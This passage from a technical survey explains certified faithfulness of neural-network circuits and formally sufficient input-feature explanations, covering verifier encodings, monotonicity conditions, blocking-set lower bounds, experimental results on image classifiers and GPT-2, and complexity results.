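|C(z) − G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in B(x, ε).

Here δ is the tolerance, and the removed components stay at fixed values, which are zero in the experiments.

*Patching robustness* keeps the input at x and varies the patching values. The removed components take the activations they have when the full network runs on another image z′, and the requirement becomes

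|C(x, patched from z′) − G(x)| ≤ δ for every z′ in B(x, ε′).

A combined test varies the input and the patching values at the same time.

Patching robustness stops the result from depending on one arbitrary patching value, but it also changes what the circuit explains. The corrupted prompts in the IOI experiments remove the information the model needs for the task, whereas a patch from an image nearly identical to x leaves most of that information in place. If the patching region shrinks to x alone, every removed component keeps its normal value and even the empty circuit is faithful. A patching-robust circuit therefore contains the components whose small variations around x matter, and may leave out components the network needs to recognise the object at all.

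### Joining the network to its circuit

A neural network verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a description of forbidden outputs, and tries to prove that no input in the region leads to a forbidden output. Hadad and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that computes linear upper and lower bounds on the neurons' values across the region. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, such as a particular ReLU being on or off, and bounds each case separately.

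A verifier takes a single network as input, but checking faithfulness requires comparing two. Bounding their outputs separately would work poorly. If both outputs range from 0 to 1 over the region, the bounds only show that they differ by at most 1, even when the networks are identical.

Hadad and colleagues therefore join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, which they call a siamese encoding. For input robustness, both halves receive the same image z, and an output is forbidden if the halves differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the circuit half runs on x while the full network runs on z′, and extra connections copy the removed components' activations from the full network into the circuit half. The combined test needs three branches: the full network on z, the circuit on z, and the full network on z′ to supply the patches.

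Verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard, so some queries take too long to finish. Most of the experiments limited branch and bound to 45 seconds and counted a query that reached the limit as unknown. A search that requires proof has to keep a component when the result is unknown. A component in a certified circuit may therefore be a breaking point, or the verifier may have run out of time before proving that it could be removed.

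### When certified faithfulness is monotone

Hadad and colleagues prove that the combined test is monotone if the patching region contains the input region and the set of activations that the patching region can produce is closed under recombination. Closure under recombination means that if one image in the patching region gives some components one set of values, and another image gives other components another set, then a single image in the region produces both sets.

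The proof adds one component c to a faithful circuit C:

1. Run the larger circuit on an input z, with the remaining components patched from z′. In this run, c computes some value v.
2. Now run C on z with the same patches, and patch c with v. Every later component receives the same values as before, so the output is the same.
3. C is faithful for every permitted patch. If this mixed patch is permitted, the output is within δ of the full network's, so the larger circuit passes too.

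The two conditions ensure that the mixed patch is permitted. The value v comes from an image in the input region and the other patches come from z′, so the patching region must contain both images and allow their activations to be mixed. In the published proof, c has the value it takes in the full network on z, although patches earlier in the network could change that value. Recombination covers this case too, because some image in the region also produces the mixed earlier activations.

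When faithfulness is monotone, one greedy pass ends at a subset-minimal circuit, because later deletions cannot make any kept component unnecessary.

Recombination almost never holds as stated in a network with two or more layers of components. All four networks in the experiments have at least two, and Hadad and colleagues do not check whether they meet the condition. Take two images, z and z′, from the patching region. The condition requires a third image that produces the first-layer activations of z and the second-layer activations of z′. But the first layer determines the second, so z and z′ must have the same second-layer activations. This applies to every pair of images, so everything after the first layer would have to be constant across the region.

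The condition is sufficient for faithfulness to be monotone, but not necessary. When it fails, monotonicity can fail too, as in the earlier network with cancelling units. In that network, unit *u* outputs x, *p* and *q* both compute ReLU(x), and the output is *u* + *p* − *q*. Both regions are the interval from 0 to 1, and δ is ½.

| Circuit | Output on z with patches from z′ | Largest error | Faithful |
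|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | z + z′ − z′ = z | 0 | Yes |
| *u*, *p* | z + z − z′ = 2z − z′ | 1 | No |
| *u*, *p*, *q* | z + z − z = z | 0 | Yes |

Here the patching region contains the input region, but *p* and *q* always have equal values, so the region cannot produce every combination. Removing any single unit from the full network causes an error of up to 1. A greedy pass therefore keeps all three units, although *u* alone is enough.

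A stricter test, monotone by construction, would let each removed component vary *independently* over an interval containing every value it could take, rather than copying patches from a single image. These intervals are easy to compute layer by layer. The test would always permit the mixed patch in the proof, and the verifier would not need a third branch. But in the example, *p* and *q* would no longer cancel when patched, so *u* alone would fail and only the full network would pass. Researchers who want guaranteed monotonicity would probably have to accept larger circuits.

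### Blocking sets and a lower bound on size

Monotonicity also allows a search for a minimum circuit from the opposite direction. A *blocking set*, also called a necessary circuit, is a set that shares a component with every faithful circuit. When faithfulness is monotone, the blocking sets are exactly the sets whose removal makes the full network unfaithful.

A circuit is then faithful exactly when it shares a component with every blocking set. Every faithful circuit does so by definition. Conversely, if a circuit C is unfaithful, the components outside C form a blocking set, because removing them leaves only C. This blocking set shares no component with C.

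The smallest set that meets every blocking set is therefore a minimum circuit. Finding it is an instance of the hitting set problem from the section on necessary circuits. If a search has found only some of the blocking sets, the smallest set that meets those may be unfaithful, but its size is a lower bound on the size of a minimum circuit.

Hadad and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. It removes single components from the full network, then pairs, then triples, and records the sets whose removal breaks faithfulness. After each round, a solver finds a smallest set that includes at least one component from every recorded set, and the algorithm tests whether that set is faithful. If it is, its size matches the lower bound, so it must be a minimum circuit.

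The method works on the ten-neuron clique network because the network is monotone. The network has a triangle of vertices 1, 2 and 3, an extra edge from 3 to 4, and eight removable neurons. It outputs 1 when at least three edge neurons are active.

| Round | Tests | Blocking sets found | Smallest set that meets them all | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 8 | Vertex 1, vertex 2, vertex 3 | Vertices 1, 2, 3 | No |
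| Pairs | 10 | Any two edges; vertex 4 with any edge of the triangle | Vertices 1, 2, 3 and edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 | Yes |

The second round skips pairs that include vertex 1, 2 or 3, because adding a neuron to a blocking set gives no new information. The first round shows that every faithful circuit includes at least three removable neurons. The second finds the minimum circuit, which has eight neurons, including the compulsory input and output neurons. The search takes 20 tests, including one check at the end of each round, whereas testing every subset would take 256. A greedy pass takes only eight tests but often misses this circuit.

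The hardness results still apply to this method. The hitting set problem is NP-complete, although modern solvers often handle large instances. The number of sets to test also grows quickly with their size, which is a particular problem in redundant networks. If a network can lose any three components and remain faithful, a search that stops at triples finds no blocking sets, and its lower bound is zero.

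Without monotonicity, the lower bound can be wrong. In the network with *u*, *p* and *q*, removing any one unit breaks faithfulness, so the algorithm records {*u*}, {*p*} and {*q*} as blocking sets. Only the full network contains a unit from each of them. The algorithm would therefore give three units as the minimum circuit size, although {*u*} is faithful.

### Certified and sampled circuits

Hadad and colleagues ran greedy passes on four networks, each trained on a different image dataset. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs in 43 classes. TaxiNet contains synthetic runway images, from which the network predicts a number used to steer a taxiing aircraft. The components are neurons in the MNIST network and convolution filters in the others. The paper gives the number of MNIST neurons as both 31 and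 34, but the layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.

Each circuit had to be faithful for a batch of three test images, which came from the same class in the three classification tasks. A sampled search tested only those three images, while a certified search required input robustness around all of them. The verifier then checked the sampled circuits over the same regions. The table gives averages over at least 100 batches:

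| Dataset | Components | Sampled: size | Sampled: time | Sampled: share robust | Certified: size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the certified circuits are robust, and on average they have between one and three more components than those found by sampling. The main drawback is the longer search, which took about 50 minutes for CIFAR-10, roughly 13,000 times as long as the sampled search.

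Three images are a very small sample, so the comparison favours certification. A search that also tried a few hundred perturbed images, or used an adversarial attack to look for ones on which the circuit fails, might have closed much of the gap with far less computation. It would not have given a proof, but the experiments do not show how much better a proof is in practice than a larger or better-chosen sample.

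The sampled circuits differed from the certified ones mainly by missing neurons. For MNIST at the same region size, a sampled circuit lacked on average 4.1 of the certified circuit's neurons and had only 0.8 extra. Hadad and colleagues looked at one added filter in a CIFAR-10 circuit for a picture of a bird. An adversarial change to the picture was concentrated below the bird, and the added filter was the only one in the circuit's first layer that responded strongly and positively there. They suggest, as an informal observation, that the filter may help stabilise the circuit.

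The guarantee covers only the regions around the three images, so a certified circuit can fail on another picture of a bird. For classifiers, it also covers only the score of the correct class, which may change by up to 2 logits (5 for GTSRB), so the circuit could still rank another class first. In a variant on MNIST, the correct class had to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. Under that test, 73 percent of the sampled circuits were robust. The sampled circuits averaged 5.2 neurons, and the certified circuits averaged 12.0.

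Enlarging the region makes the certified circuits grow towards the whole network:

| MNIST region (ε) | Sampled circuits robust | Certified size | Certified time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 46.0% | 14.5 | 677 s |
| 0.01 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| 0.05 | 0% | 28.8 | 1,700 s |

The verifier's limits probably cause part of this growth. The test checks only the correct class's output neuron, so the other nine output neurons are always superfluous. With a perfect verifier, any greedy pass would end with at most 25 of the 34 neurons, but the average at this region size is 28.8. The search also took about 50 seconds per test, slightly more than the 45-second limit on branch and bound, which suggests that many tests ran out of time.

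For patching robustness, the certified search competed with sampled searches that patch with zeros or with averages over 100 training images:

| Dataset | Zeros: size | Zeros: share robust | Averages: size | Averages: share robust | Certified: size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 s |
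| GTSRB | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 s |

The circuit sizes cannot be compared with those for input robustness because the tolerances and regions differ. The CIFAR-10 tolerance was only 0.1 logits, and all three methods kept about 90 percent of the filters, so the circuits explain little. The CIFAR-10 percentages exclude the 31 percent of cases in which the verifier timed out.

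On MNIST, the certified circuits are smaller than the sampled ones, even though they have to pass the test for infinitely many patches. Activations from nearby images are close to a component's normal value, while zeros and averages may be far from it. Halving the patching region shrank the certified circuits to 11.3 neurons, while those found with zeros stayed at 19.9.

### Search time and circuit size

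Hadad and colleagues compared the three kinds of search on the MNIST network, using the combined test on 50 single images. Each test could take up to 30 seconds. The number of tests follows from the 34 neurons:

| Search | Tests at most | Time if every test takes 30 seconds | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 6 | 3 minutes | Finishes first, with the largest circuits |
| Greedy pass | 34 | 17 minutes | Slower, with smaller circuits |
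| Blocking sets of up to three neurons | 6,579, plus one check per round | 55 hours, or 4 hours on 14 processors | Slowest, and closest to the minimum size |

The paper plots circuit size over the first ten minutes. The binary search soon stops improving, while the greedy pass keeps finding smaller circuits. The search for blocking sets can run the tests within a round in parallel because they do not depend on one another, whereas each greedy test depends on the result of the previous one.

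The output neurons may account for much of the binary search's disadvantage. If the correct class's output neuron is patched from z′, the circuit's output depends only on z′, so the circuit is faithful only if the empty circuit is too. The empty circuit was faithful for one image, where the search removed everything, and Hadad and colleagues excluded that case. For the other images, the correct class's output neuron is a breaking point of every faithful circuit, including the whole network.

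In the input-robustness experiments, the greedy pass started with the output neurons and worked backwards. A binary search in this order cannot remove any neuron that comes after the correct class's output neuron. It would return all 34 neurons for the digit 0, whose output neuron comes first, and at least 25 for the digit 9. Exempting the correct class's output neuron from removal would make the comparison fairer.

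No circuit was smaller than the lower bound from the blocking sets. Some greedy circuits matched the bound exactly, and some sets the solver proposed passed the combined test. If faithfulness is monotone in this network, all of these are minimum circuits. But the results are weak evidence that it is monotone, because in the network with *u*, *p* and *q*, the greedy circuit also matches the bound, and both are wrong. A more direct check would be to add random neurons to certified circuits and test them again.

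A greedy pass can safely treat an unknown result as unfaithful and keep the component. If a search for blocking sets did the same, it could record a set that isn't blocking and make the lower bound too high. The search has to ignore unknown results, which may lower the bound but keeps it valid.

### How far verification reaches

The largest network in these experiments has 72 components, and the MNIST network has only 10,479 trainable parameters. Hadad and colleagues say current verifiers can handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain a major challenge.

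In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply verification to language models by asking a narrower question about one layer at a time. They study replacement networks, which researchers train to imitate part of a model using many features, only a few of which are active at once. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations that pass between layers, and a transcoder imitates one multilayer perceptron. The features are easier to label than ordinary neurons, but the labels are useful only if the imitation is accurate.

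Their method resembles the siamese encoding. The original part and its replacement receive the same input, and the verifier bounds the largest possible difference between their outputs. The region contains the activations produced when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. On GPT-2 (124 million parameters), with replacement networks of 24,576 features, verifying one sentence took about 1.4 minutes per layer on a laptop.

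The certified bounds were loose, especially in later layers. Attacks also found larger actual errors there, so looseness does not fully explain the larger bounds. Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the range of possible errors reduced the certified bound by about 90 percent. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that a change in wording would leave them in the top 20. The model's own sensitivity to wording is part of the reason, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21 percent of cases.

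The proofs for single layers cannot yet be combined into a proof for the whole model. Each one assumes that the incoming activations lie in a certain region, and the proof for the previous layer would have to guarantee this. For the layer-6 autoencoder, the assumed region was about five times too small. Certifying a circuit has the same difficulty, because removing a component in an early layer changes the inputs to all later layers.

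*Certified* can also refer to the selection of components instead of their behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method that runs any discovery algorithm on many random subsets of the data and certifies which decisions to include a component would survive limited changes to the dataset. The method treats the algorithm as a black box and needs no bounds on the network's activations. However, a stable selection does not prove that the chosen components reproduce the network's output.

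If verifiers could certify a whole GPT-2 circuit in 1.4 minutes per layer for all 12 layers, a binary search over its edges would take less than five hours, while a greedy pass would take more than a year.

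## Explanations by input features

An older kind of explanation, the *sufficient reason*, always has monotone faithfulness, which certified circuits have only under special conditions. A sufficient reason keeps the whole network and selects a set of input features, such as pixels or the fields of a form, whose values determine the network's output whatever values the other features take. Barceló and colleagues give the example of a journal that uses a machine-learning system to accept or reject papers. If the system rejects every paper that has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, those two features are a sufficient reason for rejecting such a paper.

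Formally, a set S of features is a sufficient reason for the output of a network f on an input x if

f(z) = f(x) for every input z that has the same values as x on S.

The full set of features always satisfies this, so researchers look for small sets, as they do with circuits. The same four kinds of minimality apply to features as they do to circuit components.

### Adding features does no harm

Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, illustrate the idea with a network that has three binary features. A simpler network has the same sufficient reasons for the input (1, 1, 1). It outputs 1 if x₃ is 1, or if x₁ and x₂ are both 1:

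| Features fixed at 1 | Inputs still possible | Inputs among them with output 0 | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 000, 100, 010 | No |
| x₁ | 4 | 100 | No |
| x₂ | 4 | 010 | No |
| x₃ | 4 | None | Yes |
| x₁, x₂ | 2 | None | Yes |
| x₁, x₃ | 2 | None | Yes |
| x₂, x₃ | 2 | None | Yes |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | None | Yes |

In any network, a sufficient reason stays sufficient when more features are added to it. Fixing another feature only narrows the set of inputs that match the reason, so if none of them had output 0 before, none does afterwards. Adding a component to a sufficient circuit can make it insufficient, because it changes the computation, which fixing a feature does not do.

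A greedy pass that tries to free each feature in turn therefore finds a subset-minimal reason with one check per feature. In the example, trying the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ leaves {x₃}, the minimum reason. The order x₃, x₂, x₁ leaves {x₁, x₂}, which is also subset-minimal but twice as large.

The gap can be much wider. Suppose a network with 784 binary features outputs 1 if the first feature is 1 or if all the others are. On the all-ones input, a pass that starts by freeing the first feature keeps the other 783 fixed, although fixing the first alone would have been enough to guarantee the output.

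### Each check is a hard problem

A pass over 784 features takes 784 checks, but each check has to cover every combination of values of the free features. With 700 free binary features, there are 2⁷⁰⁰ combinations. Barceló and colleagues prove that checking a proposed sufficient reason for a multilayer perceptron is coNP-complete.

Checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason is hard even for a network with one hidden layer. Such a network can compute a logical formula made of alternative terms, such as "*a*, or not *a*, or both *a* and *b*", with one hidden neuron per term that outputs 1 when the term is true. The neuron computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) for "both *a* and *b*" and ReLU(1 − *a*) for "not *a*". The output neuron gives 1 if at least one term is true. For an input with output 1, the empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when the formula is true for all values of its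 variables. Deciding whether such a formula is always true is coNP-complete.

This makes even a subset-minimal reason intractable to find in general. If the formula is always true, the only subset-minimal reason is the empty set, so a fast search would also decide the formula. Circuits and reasons for a single input are hard in opposite ways:

| | Circuit | Sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| One check | One run of the circuit | coNP-complete |
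| Monotone | Not always | Always |
| Checks for a subset-minimal answer | One per component if monotone; otherwise unknown | One per feature |
| Finding the smallest answer | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The last entry is also a result by Barceló and colleagues. They compare multilayer perceptrons with two simpler kinds of model:

| Model | Checking a reason | Finding the smallest reason |
|---|---|---|
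| Perceptron with no hidden layer | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Multilayer perceptron | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

For decision trees, finding a smallest reason can be hard even though each candidate is easy to check. A perceptron without hidden layers avoids this difficulty because its features do not interact. Suppose it outputs 1 when 5x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ is at least 6, and all four features are 1. Fixing a feature guarantees that its weight is added to the sum, so we can find a smallest reason by fixing the features with the largest weights until the sum reaches the threshold. Here x₁ and x₂ guarantee a sum of 8, and no single feature guarantees 6.

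The hardness proofs of Barceló and colleagues apply to networks with a small, fixed number of layers. Adolfi and colleagues strengthened this result to networks with a single hidden layer. A version of the clique network shows how one layer can be enough. It has one binary input per vertex and one hidden neuron per edge, which is active when both endpoints are 1. The output is 1 when at least k(k−1)/2 hidden neurons are active. For the all-ones input, changing all the free features to 0 leaves the fewest hidden neurons active, so k features are a sufficient reason exactly when their vertices form a clique. This construction proves NP-hardness but not the stronger Σ₂ᵖ-hardness, because checking whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason only requires testing the case where all the free features are 0.

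### Upper and lower bounds from a verifier

The verifiers that certify circuits can also check sufficient reasons. A verifier searches for an input that agrees with x on S but is assigned a different class, and if it proves that none exists, S is sufficient. Bassan and Katz used this in 2022 to find subset-minimal reasons and to bound how much larger they could be than the smallest sufficient reason.

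Their method runs two searches in parallel. The first is a deletion pass that frees the least important pixels first, using importance estimates from LIME, a fast method for scoring features. The size of the current reason is an upper bound on the minimum. The second search looks for single features, and then pairs, whose change can alter the class while everything else stays fixed. By the same hitting-set argument as for circuits, the size of the smallest set that includes every such single feature and at least one member of every such pair is a lower bound.

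In the three-feature example, changing one feature of (1, 1, 1) never alters the output. Changing x₁ and x₃ together can alter it, and so can changing x₂ and x₃ together. Since x₃ belongs to both pairs, the lower bound on the minimum size is 1. If the deletion pass ended with {x₁, x₂}, this reason would have size 2, which is at most twice the minimum.

Bassan and Katz tested the method on 28 × 28 images from MNIST (digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), using networks with hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons. After an hour per image, the average ratio between the bounds was 1.61 for digits and 1.19 for clothing. The explanations may be closer to the minimum size than these ratios suggest, because the lower bound uses only single features and pairs. They used the 100 images in each dataset on which the network was least confident, and they note that such images tend to need larger explanations.

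Repeated binary searches can reduce the number of checks, much like the faster method described earlier for finding a subset-minimal circuit. Finding a reason of 20 pixels out of 784 this way takes about 200 checks, but finding one of 200 pixels can take more checks than deleting pixels one at a time.

Another shortcut was to treat groups of neighbouring pixels as single features. All of these searches finished within the time limit, but the resulting reasons contained more pixels.

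### Making each check cheaper

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, reduced the computation each check needs rather than the number of checks. They merged neurons that behave alike and ran the verifier on the smaller network. The smaller network outputs ranges guaranteed to contain the original network's outputs, so a reason proven sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

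When the proof fails, the verifier returns a possible counterexample, and the algorithm runs the original network on it. If the class changes, the feature has to stay in the reason. Otherwise the merging was too coarse, and the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

In their toy network, fixing the third of three input features is enough to guarantee the prediction. When three hidden neurons are merged into one, the losing class can score from 4 to 28 and the winning class from 17 to 59. These ranges overlap, so the check is inconclusive. When only two of those neurons are merged, the ranges are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55. These don't overlap, so the check confirms that the prediction can't change.

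The method ends with the same reason as ordinary deletion but takes less time. The table gives averages over 100 images per dataset, together with two methods that rely on sampling instead of proof, Anchors and SIS:

| Dataset | Deletion on the original network | Deletion with merged neurons | Time saved | Anchors: share sufficient | SIS: share sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 41% | 25% | 22% |
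| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 36% | 3% | 0% |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 56% | 17% | 6% |

Explaining a traffic sign from GTSRB still took almost three hours. With a fixed time limit, merging gives smaller reasons. After 100 seconds on MNIST, the average reason had 204 features with merging and 409 without.

These reasons hold only within a limited region around the image. The pixels outside a reason may vary only by a set amount, so one of them might still matter if it changed by more. As with certified circuits, a smaller region makes it easier to leave features out.

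The comparison with Anchors and SIS is also somewhat unfair. Both are designed to find reasons that are nearly sufficient, but a single counterexample fails the test in the table. Anchors took about a second or less per image, so it may suit a user who can tolerate rare exceptions.

### Reasons that hold with high probability

An absolute reason can be large because of a few unusual inputs. For example, suppose a network with ten binary features outputs 0 if exactly one feature is 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. It outputs 1 when all features are 0, but changing any one feature changes the output to 0. The only absolute reason for that output therefore contains all ten features, even though the network outputs 1 on 1,014 of its 1,024 possible inputs.

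A *probabilistic* reason tolerates such exceptions. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define a set S as a δ-sufficient reason for x if

Pr(f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on S) ≥ δ,

where z is a random input. Setting δ to 1 demands certainty, as before. For smaller values, adding a feature can spoil a reason. With uniformly random inputs, the ten-feature network gives these probabilities:

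| Features fixed at 0 | Chance that the output is 1 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 7 | 62.5% |
| 6 | 75% |
| 5 | 84.4% |
| 4 | 90.6% |
| 0 | 99.0% |

If δ is 0.9, the empty set is a δ-sufficient reason, but fixing five features at their actual values lowers the probability below 0.9. Fixing a feature at zero removes many inputs with several ones. The network outputs 1 on those inputs, so the inputs on which it doesn't output 1 make up a larger share of the rest.

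A deletion search on this input stops without removing any features. Freeing any one feature lowers the probability from 100 to 50 percent, so all ten features are breaking points and the full set is locally minimal. But it is not subset-minimal, because freeing six or more features together raises the probability above 90 percent again. Starting from the empty set would find the smallest reason immediately in this case, but no fast method succeeds in every case unless P = NP. According to Bassan and colleagues, Arenas and colleagues proved that finding a subset-minimal probabilistic reason is NP-hard even for decision trees with uniformly random inputs.

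Repeated passes over the features also reach a locally minimal set, after at most n(n + 1)/2 probability calculations for n features. For decision trees with independent features, each calculation takes polynomial time. For multilayer perceptrons, calculating the exact probability is as hard as counting the inputs that give a certain output, which Barceló and colleagues show to be #P-complete. Sampling can estimate the probability instead, but with 1,000 random inputs and a true probability of 90 percent, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a search can misjudge sets close to the threshold.

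### Averaging over all inputs

Bassan and colleagues restore monotonicity by explaining the network's behaviour in general instead of a single output. Their *global* probabilistic reason requires the probability above to average at least δ over random inputs x. This condition is weaker than the global faithfulness of circuits, which requires the right output on every input.

The average equals the chance that two random inputs that agree on S get the same output. Suppose that among inputs with the same values on S, a share p has output 1. Two of them get the same output with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fixing another feature splits these inputs into smaller groups, and p is the average of the groups' shares. The average of the squares of several numbers is never less than the square of the numbers' average, so the split cannot lower the probability of agreement.

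A three-feature version of the last network, which also outputs 0 when exactly one feature is 1, shows the difference:

| Features fixed | Chance of the same output, for input (0, 0, 0) | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 53.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

One deletion pass therefore finds a subset-minimal global reason. Bassan and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks, if the random inputs come from a fixed dataset, because each check only has to count rows of the dataset. Under the same assumption, finding a subset-minimal probabilistic reason for a single prediction remains intractable for neural networks unless P = NP. For circuits, by contrast, the global search is harder than the search for a single prediction.

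Using a dataset makes the checks easy but can make the reasons uninformative. If a feature has a different value in every row, such as a customer number or a very precise measurement, that feature alone meets the definition of a perfect global reason because no two rows share its value. This is true even if the network does not use the feature. Simas describes a similar effect for a controller with two hazard sensors. If only the readings 00 and 11 can occur, either sensor can be removed without changing the controller's decisions, but both are necessary if 01 and 10 can also occur.

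Bassan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed dataset and independent features, starting with no features and adding them greedily produces a global reason whose size is within a bounded factor of the minimum. For a single prediction, they prove that no fast method can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP.

Allowing exceptions can also increase the number of explanations. When δ = 1 and every combination of feature values can occur, a network has exactly one subset-minimal global reason. For smaller δ, Bassan and colleagues show that the number can grow as fast as the number of ways to choose half the features, which is 184,756 for 20 features.
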